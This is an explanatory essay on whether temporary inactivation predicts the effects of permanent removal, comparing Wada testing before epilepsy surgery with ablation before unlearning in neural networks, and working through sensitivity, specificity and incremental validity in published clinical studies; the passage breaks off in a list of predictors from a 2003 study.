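# Does ablation predict what a model loses after unlearning? Lessons from the Wada test and epilepsy surgery

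## Temporary inactivation, permanent removal and the meaning of validation

Surgeons treat some forms of epilepsy by removing the part of the brain where the seizures begin. In an anterior temporal lobectomy, they remove the front part of one temporal lobe, usually with much of the hippocampus, a structure on the lobe's inner side that the brain needs to form new memories. The operation can end the seizures, but it can also damage memory. Before some of these operations, doctors therefore use the Wada test to forecast the effects of surgery. They put one side of the brain to sleep for a few minutes and check what the patient can still say and remember.

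Researchers who study artificial neural networks use a similar technique called ablation, in which they switch off part of a network while it runs and see which abilities fail. Other researchers try to remove chosen knowledge from a model permanently, which they call unlearning, and some of them first look for where that knowledge is stored. Both fields therefore face the question of whether the effect of switching a part off temporarily predicts the effect of removing it permanently. Epilepsy clinics have decades of records on this question from patients they tested before surgery and examined again afterwards.

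### How a Wada test runs

The patient stays awake during the Wada test. *Wada test results contribute to the prediction of change in verbal learning* (Conradi, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how two German epilepsy centres performed it. A doctor threads a catheter, a thin tube, from an artery in the groin up to the internal carotid artery on one side of the neck. The doctor injects contrast medium to check where the tip lies and whether blood crosses to the other half of the brain, then injects a short-acting barbiturate, usually amobarbital. Each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body, so the hand opposite the injection loses its grip, and the brain waves over the injected side slow down. Once both signs appear, the examiner has a few minutes to test the patient.

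The examiner tests language first by asking the patient to talk, follow instructions, repeat sentences, name objects and read words. If the anesthetized hemisphere carries language, the patient falls silent or makes errors until the drug wears off.

The examiner also shows the patient things to remember. *Diagnostic Utility of Wada Memory Asymmetries*, by Loring, Bowden and colleagues, describes how this was done at the Medical College of Georgia. Starting 30 to 45 seconds after the injection, the examiner showed the patient eight common objects. Each stayed in view for four to eight seconds while the examiner said its name twice, holding the patient's eyes open if necessary. Once strength and language had returned and at least ten minutes had passed, the patient saw the eight objects again, mixed with 16 new ones, and had to pick out the familiar ones. The score was the number of objects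 correctly recognised minus half the number of false alarms. Because the patient sees the objects while one hemisphere is anaesthetised but is tested after it has recovered, a low score points to a failure to form the memory.

The team then repeats the procedure on the other side. Suppose a patient recognises seven objects with two false alarms after the left injection (a score of 6), and three objects with two false alarms after the right injection (a score of 2). The Wada memory asymmetry is the difference between the scores, 6 − 2 = 4. This patient remembers better with the right hemisphere alone than with the left alone, a sign of weakness in the left temporal lobe.

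For a patient about to have part of the left temporal lobe removed, the left injection simulates the operation. It tests the right side's ability to sustain memory by itself, which clinicians call its functional reserve. The right injection tests how much memory the left side still supports, called its functional adequacy, and therefore how much the patient could lose. Clinicians have disagreed about which score better predicts memory decline.

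### Why surgeons came to use it

*History of the Wada Test* (Loring and Meador, 2019) traces the method to the Japanese physician Juhn Wada's interest in electroshock treatment, not epilepsy surgery. Electroshock often impaired patients' speech and memory. Wada wanted to know whether it would still work if it spared the hemisphere that carries language, and he planned to anaesthetise that hemisphere so that the convulsion could not spread to it. Before he could try this, he met a patient with a gunshot wound to the head whose seizures no standard drug would stop. When Wada injected amobarbital into the man's carotid artery, the seizures stopped at once, and the man temporarily could not speak or move one side of his body. In 1949 Wada published observations on 15 psychiatric patients, all of whom developed aphasia, a loss of language, after an injection on the left.

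Wada brought the technique to the Montreal Neurological Institute in 1954, where the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleagues wanted to know before operating which hemisphere supported a patient's language. By then they were equally worried about memory. Penfield had recruited the psychologist Brenda Milner to study how surgery affected patients' thinking. Milner (2022) recalls an engineer, P.B., who still had seizures after an operation to remove a small part of his left temporal lobe. In a second operation, Penfield removed the hippocampus and the tissue around it. Afterwards P.B. asked, "What have you people done to my memory?" He could no longer form lasting memories.

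Surgeons in the early 1950s did not yet understand the hippocampus's role in forming memories. The strongest evidence came later, from removal on both sides. Scoville and Milner (1957) reported in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* that H.M. became amnesic after such an operation in 1953. But P.B. had lost tissue on only one side. Penfield and Milner suspected that his other temporal lobe was already damaged, so the surgeon had unknowingly removed the only working one. An autopsy later confirmed such damage in one of their two early cases.

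In 1962 Milner and two colleagues published a version of the Wada test meant to identify these patients in advance, by giving them items to remember while one hemisphere was anesthetized. Loring and Meador list three conditions for the test to work. Silencing one healthy side must not by itself cause general amnesia. The drug must silence the hippocampus and its surroundings. If the opposite temporal lobe is diseased, the injection must leave the patient with no working temporal lobe, and so with a visible memory failure. Brain imaging has since replaced the test in many hospitals, above all for language. It has replaced the test less completely for memory, and *Selective correlation of hippocampal volumes with WADA memory scores* cites doubts about how reliably imaging measures memory.

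### Switching off part of a network

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The numbers passing through the layers are called activations, and they change with every input. Language models usually use a design called a transformer, in which researchers may study a single neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, which carries information from one position in a text to another.

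An ablation overwrites the activations of one such component during a single run and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model is intact on the next run. The activations have to be replaced with something because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no value that means "off". Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on some other input. The choice can change the result considerably.

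Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a component A in a model M as a difference:

Δ = (error of M with A ablated) − (error of M intact)

The larger the gap, the more the task depends on A. Li and Janson also explain why the gap can be misleading. Overwriting A deletes information that later layers needed, which is the effect researchers want to measure. But the replacement value may also feed false information into those layers, so that the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing. Part of Δ may then reflect the interference rather than A's contribution to the task. The Wada test has a similar problem. Some patients become agitated or too drowsy after the injection, and a poor memory score is then weak evidence about the hippocampus. The Georgia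 team repeated such tests at a lower dose.

### Removing knowledge for good

Unlearning changes the model's weights. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) describes it as removing specific information, such as personal data, from a model that has already learned it. The researcher prepares a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, such as questions and answers about a person's telephone number, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. After successful unlearning, the model no longer gives the unwanted answers, even to reworded questions, and its behaviour on the retain set has hardly changed. Unlearning should also require less computation than training a new model without the unwanted data.

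One family of methods trains the model further to make the answers in the forget set less likely, using the retain set to preserve its other behaviour. Another family first locates the weights or components that seem to store the knowledge and then alters only those. Localisation matters most for this second family, since a wrong location means altering the wrong weights. It is also hard to tell from the model's answers alone whether unlearning has succeeded, because knowledge missing from the answers may still be in the weights. If it is, a little further training can bring it back, which researchers call relearning.

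### The correspondence and its first limits

| | Epilepsy surgery | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary test | Wada test | Ablation |
| Permanent step | Anterior temporal lobectomy | Unlearning |
| Aim | Freedom from seizures | Loss of the target capability (forget set) |
| Unwanted cost | Memory decline | Collateral damage (retain set) |

Researchers have long compared ablation with brain lesions. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) explicitly borrowed the method from neuroscience, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) introduces ablations as the counterpart of lesion studies. The table takes the comparison further than either paper. Its pairing is an analogy, which can suggest what to measure in a network but cannot establish what the result will be.

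Ablation is much more precise than the Wada test. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, class the Wada test as non-specific and as affecting a whole hemisphere, whereas the surgeon removes part of one lobe. A patient normally has one injection on each side, but a researcher can ablate a single attention head and repeat the test at will. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT. Unlike clinicians, researchers can also switch off randomly chosen units for comparison, as *The LLM Language Network* did.

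The Wada test and ablation also measure different things. Milner designed the memory test to predict whether surgery would damage a patient's memory. It gives only indirect evidence about whether surgery will stop the seizures, because weak memory on one side suggests that they start there. In an ablation, the researcher usually measures the capability that unlearning is meant to remove, and has to run separate tasks to find out what else the model might lose. The permanent steps also differ, because a surgeon removes tissue that the drug had at least partly silenced, while unlearning may change weights far from the component that the researcher ablated.

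### What matters now and what will be lost

Even a perfectly precise test could fail as a forecast, because a system can learn to function without a part it once depended on. Bell and Bultitude recount an experiment by Otchy and colleagues on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of the forebrain disrupted the birds' song. Permanently destroying the same region also disrupted it, but the song recovered within a day or two. The silencing had disturbed activity in a second region downstream, which returned to normal by itself.

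The explanation was different in mice. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) trained mice to detect faint visual patterns and then used light to silence the primary visual cortex. When they silenced it on a third of the trials, the mice did badly on those trials. When they kept it silent through whole sessions, the mice recovered much of their ability by the first full day, but the deficit returned once the researchers went back to occasional silencing. The mice evidently relied on the visual cortex whenever it was available and used other circuits when it was not. Brief silencing therefore showed what the animals normally used, but it would have been a poor guide to what they would lose if the cortex stayed silent.

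Errors in the other direction are also possible, because removal can destroy nerve fibres that only pass through a region. Bell and Bultitude describe monkeys that, after surgeons sucked out part of the frontal lobe, had trouble relearning which choices brought a reward. This trouble was largely absent when researchers instead killed the cells there with a toxin that spared the passing fibres.

A network can recover a lost function only through training, because its weights do not otherwise change. Unlearning is itself a form of training, and people often train the model further afterwards, so other parts may take over the function. An ablation is evidence that a part matters now, on the inputs tested and with the rest of the model held fixed. The claim that removing the part will cause a particular lasting loss needs separate evidence, because it concerns a different model at a later time.

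### How to judge a forecast

To validate a test in this sense is to record its result before the removal, measure the outcome afterwards, and compare the two. How well the result forecasts an outcome that someone measures later and independently is the test's predictive validity. Take an invented group of 100 patients who all had a Wada test and then surgery:

| | Memory declined | Memory held | Total |
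|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Passed the test | 5 | 64 | 69 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the test flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the test did not flag, here 64 of 80, or 80 percent. The base rate is the share of all patients who had the outcome, here 20 percent.

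Despite these respectable figures, only 48 percent of the 31 patients who failed the test went on to decline. The test correctly predicted the outcome for 79 patients, one fewer than if a doctor had simply predicted that everyone's memory would hold. The test is still informative, because patients who failed were about seven times as likely to decline as those who passed, but overall accuracy doesn't reflect this.

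A failed test is even weaker evidence when the outcome is rarer. If only 2 percent of patients decline and the test has the same sensitivity and specificity, then among 1,000 patients, 15 of the 20 who will decline fail the test, as do 196 of the 980 who will not. A patient who fails therefore has a 7 percent chance of decline.

What the test is checked against also matters. Loring and colleagues calculated sensitivity and specificity for the side on which patients later had surgery. That shows how well the memory scores agree with the doctors' other evidence about where the seizures begin, but not how the patients fared. Boglioni and colleagues warn of a similar problem in networks, where checking one localisation method against the locations another method picked measures only whether the two agree.

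Finally, a good forecast can still be unnecessary. If an ordinary memory questionnaire had picked out the same 31 patients, the injection would have had predictive validity but no incremental validity, because it would not have improved on the forecast from the cheaper questionnaire. Conradi and colleagues tested for incremental validity by first predicting memory change from age, medical history and earlier memory scores, then adding the Wada results to see how much more of the variation this explained.

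The same table would work for unlearning, with removal attempts in place of patients. Its rows would show whether ablating a component made the target answer fail, and its columns whether the answer stayed lost after unlearning aimed at that component. A second table would do the same for damage to the retain set. The more easily obtained information might be how often the fact occurred in the training data, or how confident the model's answer was beforehand.

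## Wada memory scores and freedom from seizures after surgery

Several teams have checked whether Wada memory scores also forecast the main aim of surgery, an end to the seizures. Loring, Meador and colleagues (1994), in *Wada memory performance predicts seizure outcome following anterior temporal lobectomy*, compared the scores of 55 patients with their condition a year after the operation. All the patients were under 45, and their scans showed no structural damage other than scarring. Those who became seizure free had larger Wada memory asymmetries on average than those who did not. The team also divided the patients at an asymmetry of three objects out of a possible eight:

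| | Seizure free | Seizures continued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry of three or more | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| Asymmetry below three | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Total | 44 | 11 | 55 |

Among patients with the larger asymmetry, 89 percent became seizure free, against 63 percent of the others.

### A real association and a losing rule

Suppose a doctor uses this table to predict freedom from seizures for patients with an asymmetry of at least three objects and continuing seizures for everyone else. The predictions would be correct for 32 of the 44 patients who became seizure free, a sensitivity of 73 percent, and for 7 of the 11 who did not, a specificity of 64 percent. Overall, they would be correct for 39 of the 55 patients, or 71 percent. A doctor who ignored the test and predicted freedom from seizures for everyone would be correct for 44, or 80 percent.

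The two forecasts differ only for the 19 patients with small asymmetries. The rule gets seven of them right and twelve wrong, and the blanket forecast does the reverse. In general, if *n* patients fall below the cut-off and a share *p* of them become seizure free, then

extra correct forecasts from the rule = *n*(1 − *p*) − *np* = *n*(1 − 2*p*)

With *n* = 19 and *p* = 12/19, this comes to −5. The rule can do better only if *p* is below one half, that is, if most patients with small asymmetries continue to have seizures.

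A significance test checks something different, namely whether 89 percent and 63 percent are further apart than chance would readily explain. They can be, and still both lie above 50 percent. (The evidence for a difference is a little weaker than the paper's p < 0.01 suggests. A chi-square test on the counts gives about 0.02, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, about 0.035.)

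The score is still useful for ranking patients by risk. Seizures continued in 11 percent of the patients with large asymmetries and in 37 percent of those with small ones. Counting correct forecasts gives equal weight to wrong predictions of success and of failure, though one is usually worse for the patient. Someone with disabling seizures might accept an operation with a 63 percent chance of ending them, but might also want to know that the risk of failure is higher than usual. The doctors might look harder for a second source of seizures before operating.

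Other groups found much the same pattern. Lancman, Benbadis and colleagues (1998), in *Sensitivity and specificity of asymmetric recall on WADA test to predict outcome*, studied 108 consecutive patients and set the cut-off at a 30 percent asymmetry in recall. Seizures stopped in 87 percent of patients above the cut-off, but also in 62 percent of those below it. Their figures imply that about two thirds of all the patients became seizure free, and that predicting this only for patients above the cut-off would have been right for little more than half. A large asymmetry was still a very good sign. When the team also counted patients with only rare seizures as successes, every patient above the cut-off qualified.

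*Wada Memory Performance Predicts Degree of Seizure Relief after Epilepsy Surgery* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2002) used only the direction of the memory asymmetry in children. Of the 63 children whose weaker side matched the side of surgery, 47 became seizure free, as did 29 of the other 49. Predicting seizure freedom only for children with a match is therefore right for 67 of the 112, while predicting it for every child is right for 76. *Wada Memory Performance Predicts Seizure Outcome after Epilepsy Surgery in Children* (Westerveld, Lee and colleagues, 2003), a later report on 156 children, gave success rates of 75 percent with a match and 56 percent without. Both rates are again above one half, so predicting success for every child would again be right more often.

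The rule does beat the base rate in two smaller groups. In *Prediction of Postoperative Outcome in Drug-Resistant Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, Hanaya, Hosoyama and colleagues (2019) rated outcomes on the Engel scale. Most of these studies treat its best grade, class I, as seizure free. Of the 29 patients with a clear memory asymmetry, 27 reached class I, compared with 4 of the 9 without one. The rule therefore predicts 32 of the 38 outcomes correctly, while predicting class I for everyone gets 31 right.

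*Outcome after temporal lobectomy in bilateral temporal lobe epilepsy* (Sirven, Malamut and colleagues, 1997) looked at harder cases, in which electrodes inside the skull had recorded seizures starting separately in both temporal lobes. Surgeons operated on 15 of these patients, and 10 became seizure free. Seven of those 10 had either a Wada result pointing to one side or scarring in only one hippocampus, and none of the other five patients had either. Predicting seizure freedom only for patients with at least one of these findings is right for 12 of the 15, while predicting it for everyone is right for 10. The sample is very small, and the rule combines the Wada test with brain imaging, but a test can improve a forecast more when success is less certain.

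### Why a memory score carries information about seizures

The memory score is only indirect evidence about seizures, and a shared cause probably links the two. In many of these patients, one hippocampus has lost cells and shrunk, a condition called mesial temporal sclerosis. The damage weakens memory on that side, and seizures often start in or near the damaged tissue. Weak memory on one side therefore suggests that the seizures start there, in which case removing the tissue should end them.

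Tissue from the operations supports the first part of this explanation. *The neural substrate of memory impairment demonstrated by the intracarotid amobarbital procedure* (1991) measured the density of nerve cells in the hippocampus after surgery on 46 patients. Some patients had shown no memory when the drug left only the diseased hemisphere working. They had significantly fewer cells in one part of the hippocampus, CA3, than patients who had remembered something. Cell loss in the other parts was unrelated to the Wada results.

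Hippocampal shrinkage does not fully explain poor Wada memory scores. *Selective correlation of hippocampal volumes with WADA memory scores* covers 48 patients, 21 of them with mesial temporal sclerosis. In those 21, the difference in volume between the two hippocampi on brain scans correlated strongly with the difference in memory scores (R = 0.774). In the other 27, the correlation was near zero (R = 0.019). Yet 14 of those 27 failed the memory test on one side, always the side of the visible lesion or seizure onset. The researchers suggest that these patients may have damage in tissue that feeds the hippocampus, abnormalities too subtle to see on a scan, or electrical discharges between seizures that disrupt memory.

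The scores also indicate the side of the seizure source in larger groups. In their later study of 324 surgical patients, Loring and colleagues subtracted each patient's score after the right injection from the score after the left. A randomly chosen patient with a left-sided seizure source had a higher difference than a randomly chosen patient with a right-sided one 89 percent of the time.

If the link depends on damage to the temporal lobe, it should be stronger when surgeons operate on that lobe. Westerveld's team studied 156 children, 68 of whom had surgery elsewhere in the brain. Among all the children, those who became seizure free remembered 19.3 percent more items after the injection on the side of surgery than those who still had seizures. Among children who had temporal lobe surgery, the gap was 27.7 percent.

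If a test predicts an outcome because both share a cause, the test is less useful when doctors can observe that cause more easily. Sperling, Saykin and colleagues (1994), in *Predictors of outcome after anterior temporal lobectomy*, tested part of this in 117 patients, who each had nine items to remember. Patients who remembered worse with the operated hemisphere than with the other were more likely to become seizure free, even after the team adjusted for other predictors, including the age at which a patient first faced a risk of epilepsy, the presence of a tumour, and IQ. The Wada test therefore added predictive information beyond those factors. Adjusting for hippocampal scarring on a scan would be a stricter test, but scarring is not among the factors they name.

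The results from the Japanese patients weakly suggest that the Wada test can add information to a scan. Seven of the nine patients without a clear memory asymmetry had a visible lesion on one side. Such a lesion is normally an encouraging finding, but only four of the seven reached Engel class I.

Sperling and colleagues also found that the direction of the asymmetry mattered but its size did not. This conflicts with the cut-offs of three objects and 30 percent, which both depend on size. If size carries information, a single cut-off discards some of it. In the 324-patient study, 40 of the 172 patients with left-sided surgery had a difference above +4, while no patient with right-sided surgery did. Scores near zero occurred in both groups, so they were much weaker evidence.

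### When the asymmetry points the other way

In a patient whose seizures start on the left, clinicians expect better memory after the left injection than after the right, because the healthy right side is still working. They call this pattern an expected asymmetry, and they call the opposite pattern unexpected or reversed.

The direction is easy to misread because researchers subtract in different orders. Loring and colleagues subtract the score after the right injection from the score after the left, so the patient in the earlier example (6 after the left injection, 2 after the right) would get +4. *Selective correlation of hippocampal volumes with WADA memory scores* subtracts the right hemisphere's score from the left hemisphere's, so the same patient would get −4 (or −50 percent, on its scale). Both results point to weakness on the left. Hanaya and colleagues divided the score of the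 hemisphere that carries language by the score of the other, so their index shows whether a patient's memory is lopsided but not whether the weaker side is the one due for surgery. They checked this separately and found that it was in 26 of the 29 patients with a clear asymmetry.

An unexpected asymmetry could mean that the other temporal lobe is also damaged, or that the seizures start there. *Memory outcome after left anterior temporal lobectomy* (2001) compares 12 patients who had the expected asymmetry with 9 who had the reverse, all of whom had surgery on the left. The reversed group had poorer seizure control and a worse memory outcome.

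A much larger series did not confirm the result for left-sided surgery. *Wada Memory Asymmetry as a Predictor of Surgical Outcome* (Majors, Garcia and colleagues, 2003) examined 97 patients who had surgery on the left and 105 who had it on the right. The asymmetry was unexpected in 38 percent of the left-sided patients, and its direction did not predict whether their seizures would stop (p = 0.66). Among the right-sided patients, an unexpected asymmetry did predict a worse outcome (p = 0.03), but this finding rests on only about ten people (9.5 percent).

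Majors and colleagues suggest that language explains the difference. The left injection usually suppresses language as well as memory, so patients may remember fewer objects because they could not name or understand them. In a patient with a left-sided seizure source, this lowers the score that should be higher, and can make the asymmetry look unexpected even when the right temporal lobe is healthy. In a patient with a right-sided source, the same effect exaggerates the expected pattern, so language loss is less likely to explain an unexpected result. This account is consistent with the 324-patient study, where the best cutoff between left-sided and right-sided patients was −2 rather than zero. Loring and colleagues also attribute that shift to language loss after left injections.

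Tracy, Sperling and colleagues (2002), in *Wada Prediction of Surgical Outcome in Anterior Temporal Lobectomy*, found the reverse in 357 patients. The memory asymmetry was the best predictor of seizure control after surgery on the left, but no combination of their measures predicted it significantly after surgery on the right. They also report better outcomes when "ipsilateral memory was superior", which they interpret as good memory in the hemisphere due for surgery. Taken literally, that contradicts the other studies, in which weak memory on that side went with better outcomes. If "ipsilateral" referred to the side of the injection, the result would agree with them. Until someone checks how the team coded the scores, the study is poor evidence for either direction.

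### Laser surgery

Surgeons can also use laser ablation, which destroys the hippocampus and the neighbouring amygdala with heat and leaves most of the temporal lobe in place. Unlike the ablation of a network component, it is permanent. Cummings, Banari and colleagues (2017), in *Is Wada memory asymmetry associated with seizure outcome*, followed 19 patients after this operation. Patients were expected to score higher after the injection on the side of surgery than after the other injection, and the study counted an asymmetry only if this difference exceeded 25 percent. Asymmetry was not detectably associated with outcome at six months, at one year or at the last follow-up. But 78 percent of the patients were in Engel class I at the last follow-up, and with only about four patients doing worse, the study could easily have missed a strong association. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that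 their sample may have been too small.

Success is less common in some other groups of laser surgery patients. HMP Global Learning Network's *Clinical Predictors of One-Year Seizure Freedom After SLAH* summarises a study at Emory University in which 49.5 percent of patients were seizure free after a year. Predicting the same outcome for every patient would be right only about half the time, so almost any finding that truly separates patients would predict better. The Emory team gave points for each of eight clinical findings, including sclerosis on a scan and abnormal discharges confined to one temporal lobe. Patients with six points or more had a 70 to 80 percent chance of becoming seizure free, and the combined score predicted outcome better than sclerosis alone.

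### A possible shared cause in networks

An ablation score might predict unlearning in the same indirect way. Suppose researchers ablate one component of a language model and record how poorly the model then recalls each of many facts. They later try to make the model unlearn each fact by altering that component, and they succeed best with the facts that the ablation disrupted most. They might naturally conclude that the component stores those facts.

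But some of the facts may have appeared only a few times in training, so that the model learned them weakly. Almost any interference might then disrupt them, and almost any unlearning method might remove them. The correlation would come entirely from how firmly the model had learned each fact, not from the choice of component. Researchers could test this hypothesis by checking whether the score predicts success equally well when they alter a different component. If it does, they could still use the score to predict which facts will be easy to remove, but not to choose which weights to change.

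The analogy fails here because the shared cause of the memory score and the outcome in epilepsy is the damaged hippocampus, which is also the tissue the surgeon should remove. A forecast that depends on how often a fact appeared in the training data doesn't identify which part of the network unlearning should change.

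## Wada memory scores and verbal memory decline after surgery

Patients rarely develop severe amnesia after surgery on one temporal lobe, but many lose some verbal memory, the ability to remember words, stories and conversations. The risk is higher after surgery on the side that controls language, usually the left. The Wada test should predict this loss better than it predicts seizures, because the examiner tests memory directly while the drug inactivates at least some of the tissue the surgeon plans to remove.

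### The difference between the two sides

In *Wada memory asymmetries predict verbal memory decline after anterior temporal lobectomy*, Loring, Meador and colleagues (1995) studied 17 patients who had surgery on the left temporal lobe. Each patient learned a list of 12 words before the operation and again about a year later. The team counted a fall of 40 points as a decline because that was one standard deviation of earlier patients' scores. Seven of the 17 patients declined.

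For these patients the left injection simulates the operation. Yet the memory score after it did not predict who would decline, and neither did the score after the right injection. The difference between the two scores did. It averaged 3.0 objects in the patients who declined and 5.3 in the others. The team then divided the patients at a difference of 2.5 objects:

| | Word-list memory declined | Memory held | Total |
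|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry below 2.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Asymmetry of 2.5 or more | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 17 |

Predicting decline only for patients without a clear asymmetry is correct for 13 of the 17 patients, compared with 10 for predicting that no one's memory would decline. The asymmetry rule therefore beats the base rate, unlike most of the rules for predicting seizures.

The result is fragile, however. The team chose the cut-off after seeing how far apart the groups were in these same patients, which tends to make a rule look more accurate than it will be in new ones. The paper gives p < 0.03 for the table, but Fisher's exact test gives about 0.10. The rule also did less well on a second test, in which patients repeated a short story immediately after hearing it. All five patients without a clear asymmetry declined, but so did five of the ten with one. The rule is therefore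 right for 10 of 15 patients, exactly as many as if a doctor had predicted decline for everyone. (The paper's text counts nine patients with a decline on this test, and its table ten.)

The study also included only patients who were free of seizures a year after surgery. Loring and colleagues had good reason to exclude the others, because continuing seizures can themselves impair memory. But a doctor advising a patient before the operation does not know whether the seizures will stop. Patients with small asymmetries are also less likely to become seizure free, so the restriction probably excluded a larger share of them than of other patients.

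Loring and colleagues attribute the asymmetry's predictive value to the condition of the left hippocampus. When it is badly scarred, the patient remembers little after the right injection, so the asymmetry is large, and surgery removes little working tissue. A patient with a fairly healthy left hippocampus remembers well after either injection, so the asymmetry is small, and surgery can do more harm to memory. If this explanation is right, the score after the right injection should predict decline by itself, and it is puzzling that it did not. Subtracting one score from the other may help because it cancels whatever lowers both, such as drowsiness or a generally poor memory. Or the link between the right-injection score and decline may have been too weak to detect in 17 patients. *Evaluating the Contributions of State of the Art Assessment Techniques* (Lineweaver, Morris and colleagues, 2006)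 cites other studies of left-sided surgery in which single scores did predict decline. In some, patients who declined had scored poorly after the left injection, and in another they had scored well after the right one.

Asymmetry also predicted verbal memory decline well in a much larger group of children. *Prediction of verbal memory decline after epilepsy surgery in children* (Lee, Westerveld and colleagues, 2005) compared 93 children who had the expected asymmetry with 39 who did not. Verbal memory held in 77 percent of the first group, while 80 percent of the second had lower scores for recalling a passage. At those rates, predicting decline only for children without the expected asymmetry would be right for about 103 of the 132, while predicting no decline for any child would be right for about 80. But even a small drop seems to have counted as a lower score, and scores can drop for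 reasons unrelated to surgery.

### Measuring decline against patients who had no operation

A patient who takes a memory test twice will rarely get the same score, even without surgery in between. Practice usually raises the second score. Luck also affects scores. Someone who scores unusually high the first time was probably a little lucky and will tend to score closer to the average the second time, while someone who scores unusually low will tend to improve. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

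Researchers can allow for both effects with regression-based norms. They give the test twice to people with epilepsy who have not had surgery and work out a formula that predicts the second score from the first. They then compare each surgical patient's second score with the formula's prediction:

z = (score after surgery − score expected without surgery) ÷ typical error of the prediction

Suppose, using invented numbers, that unoperated patients who first score 120 average 118 the second time, that those who first score 80 average 90, and that the typical error is 8 points. One surgical patient falls from 120 to 112. That is 6 points below the expected 118, so z is −6/8, or −0.75, which is well within the normal variation. Another patient scores 80 both times, missing the 10-point improvement that unoperated patients show, so z is −10/8, or −1.25. Lineweaver and colleagues counted any z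 below −1.04 as a decline, so they would have classed the second patient as having declined and the first as stable, even though only the first patient's raw score fell.

Practice can also hide a real loss in a single patient. *Structural versus functional prediction of memory change following anterior temporal lobectomy* (Loring, Meador and colleagues, 2004) describes a 21-year-old student, E.G., who had surgery on the left side of his brain. A year later, his general memory score had fallen only from 120 to 117. But his delayed memory for spoken material fell from 124 to 108, while his delayed memory for pictures rose from 100 to 122, a rise that Loring and colleagues attributed to practice. E.G. found his courses much harder and gave up his computer science major, though he said he would have chosen the operation again.

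E.G.'s brain scan had shown a shrunken left hippocampus, normally a sign that the patient has little memory to lose on that side. But in the Wada test, he had recognised all eight objects after each injection. That result was a better warning than the scan, but so were his high scores on ordinary memory tests, which required no injection.

### What the test adds to cheaper information

Lineweaver and colleagues put this comparison to 87 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, 37 with surgery on the left and 50 on the right. All had language on the left. The team first predicted decline from the side of surgery, ordinary memory tests and the volume of each hippocampus on a scan. They then added the Wada memory scores. The table shows the percentage of patients whom each forecast classified correctly:

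| Memory measure | Predicting no decline for everyone | Side, memory tests and scan | After adding Wada scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken material, immediate | 82 | 85 | no significant gain |
| Spoken material, delayed | 74 | 78 | no significant gain |
| Visual material, immediate | 80 | 83 | no significant gain |
| Visual material, delayed | 72 | 78 | 81 |

The one gain amounts to two or three patients and was in visual memory, whereas the main worry after left-sided surgery is verbal memory. Lineweaver and colleagues suggest this is because their Wada test presented even its words visually.

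The gap between significant and nonsignificant results was small, though. The team tested each gain with a chi-square statistic, which had to exceed 9.49 to count as significant. It reached 9.6 for delayed visual memory and 8.5 for immediate memory of spoken material. The p-values were about 0.048 and 0.075, so they hardly justify concluding that the Wada test helps with one kind of memory and not the other. If the four measures were independent, there would also be nearly a one in five chance of at least one passing the threshold by luck.

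Another difficulty is that few of these patients declined. The cut-off of −1.04 labels 15 percent of unoperated patients as declining, purely because scores vary. On immediate memory for spoken material, 18 percent of the surgical patients declined, or about 16 people, when about 13 would have done so without an operation. No brain test can predict a drop caused by chance variation. Decline was more common after left-sided surgery, at 32 percent on the immediate measure and 38 percent on the delayed one, but the researchers did not analyse those 37 patients separately. The researchers also note that doctors may already have steered patients with worrying results away from surgery.

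In three studies of left-sided surgery, the Wada test added little or nothing to predictions of verbal memory. Elshorst, Pohlmann-Eden and colleagues (2009), in *Postoperative memory prediction in left temporal lobe epilepsy*, followed 59 patients, 30 percent of whom declined. A learning score from before surgery and a five-point rating of the scan together explained 45 percent of the variation in memory outcome, and the Wada scores did not contribute significantly. Binder and colleagues (2008), in *Use of preoperative functional MRI to predict verbal memory decline*, studied 60 patients. Functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen to show which brain regions become more active during a task, improved the prediction, and adding the Wada results did not improve it further.

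*WADA test for postoperative memory prediction in left TLE* (Bruzsa, Walther and colleagues, 2023) reports on 36 patients. Verbal memory before surgery and the amount of hippocampus removed were particularly important for predicting verbal memory change. The Wada score for the healthy side helped predict figural memory, the memory for shapes and designs. The paper concludes that most patients no longer need the Wada test, but that it can help some, such as those whose ordinary memory test results are inconsistent.

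Langfitt, Tracy and colleagues (2004) considered Wada memory alongside other candidate predictors in *Side of Surgery and Hippocampal Sclerosis Are Sole Predictors*. As the title indicates, they kept only the two predictors it names and not Wada memory.

Ordinary memory tests help predict decline because patients with good memory before surgery decline most. They have more working tissue to lose. Regression to the mean exaggerates this pattern in studies that use raw differences, but it does not seem to explain all of it. *Cross-material memory prediction*, published in 2026, still describes verbal memory before surgery as the most consistent predictor of verbal memory change after surgery on the left.

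### Studies in which the Wada test did help

Stroup and colleagues (2003), in *Predicting verbal memory decline following anterior temporal lobectomy (ATL)*, studied 132 consecutive patients with surgery on either side. Before the analysis, they chose five signs that the tissue due for removal still worked:

- surgery on the side that carries language
- a scan showing something other than scarring confined to one hippocampus
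- good immediate verbal memory
- good delayed verbal memory
- good Wada memory after the injection opposite the seizure source

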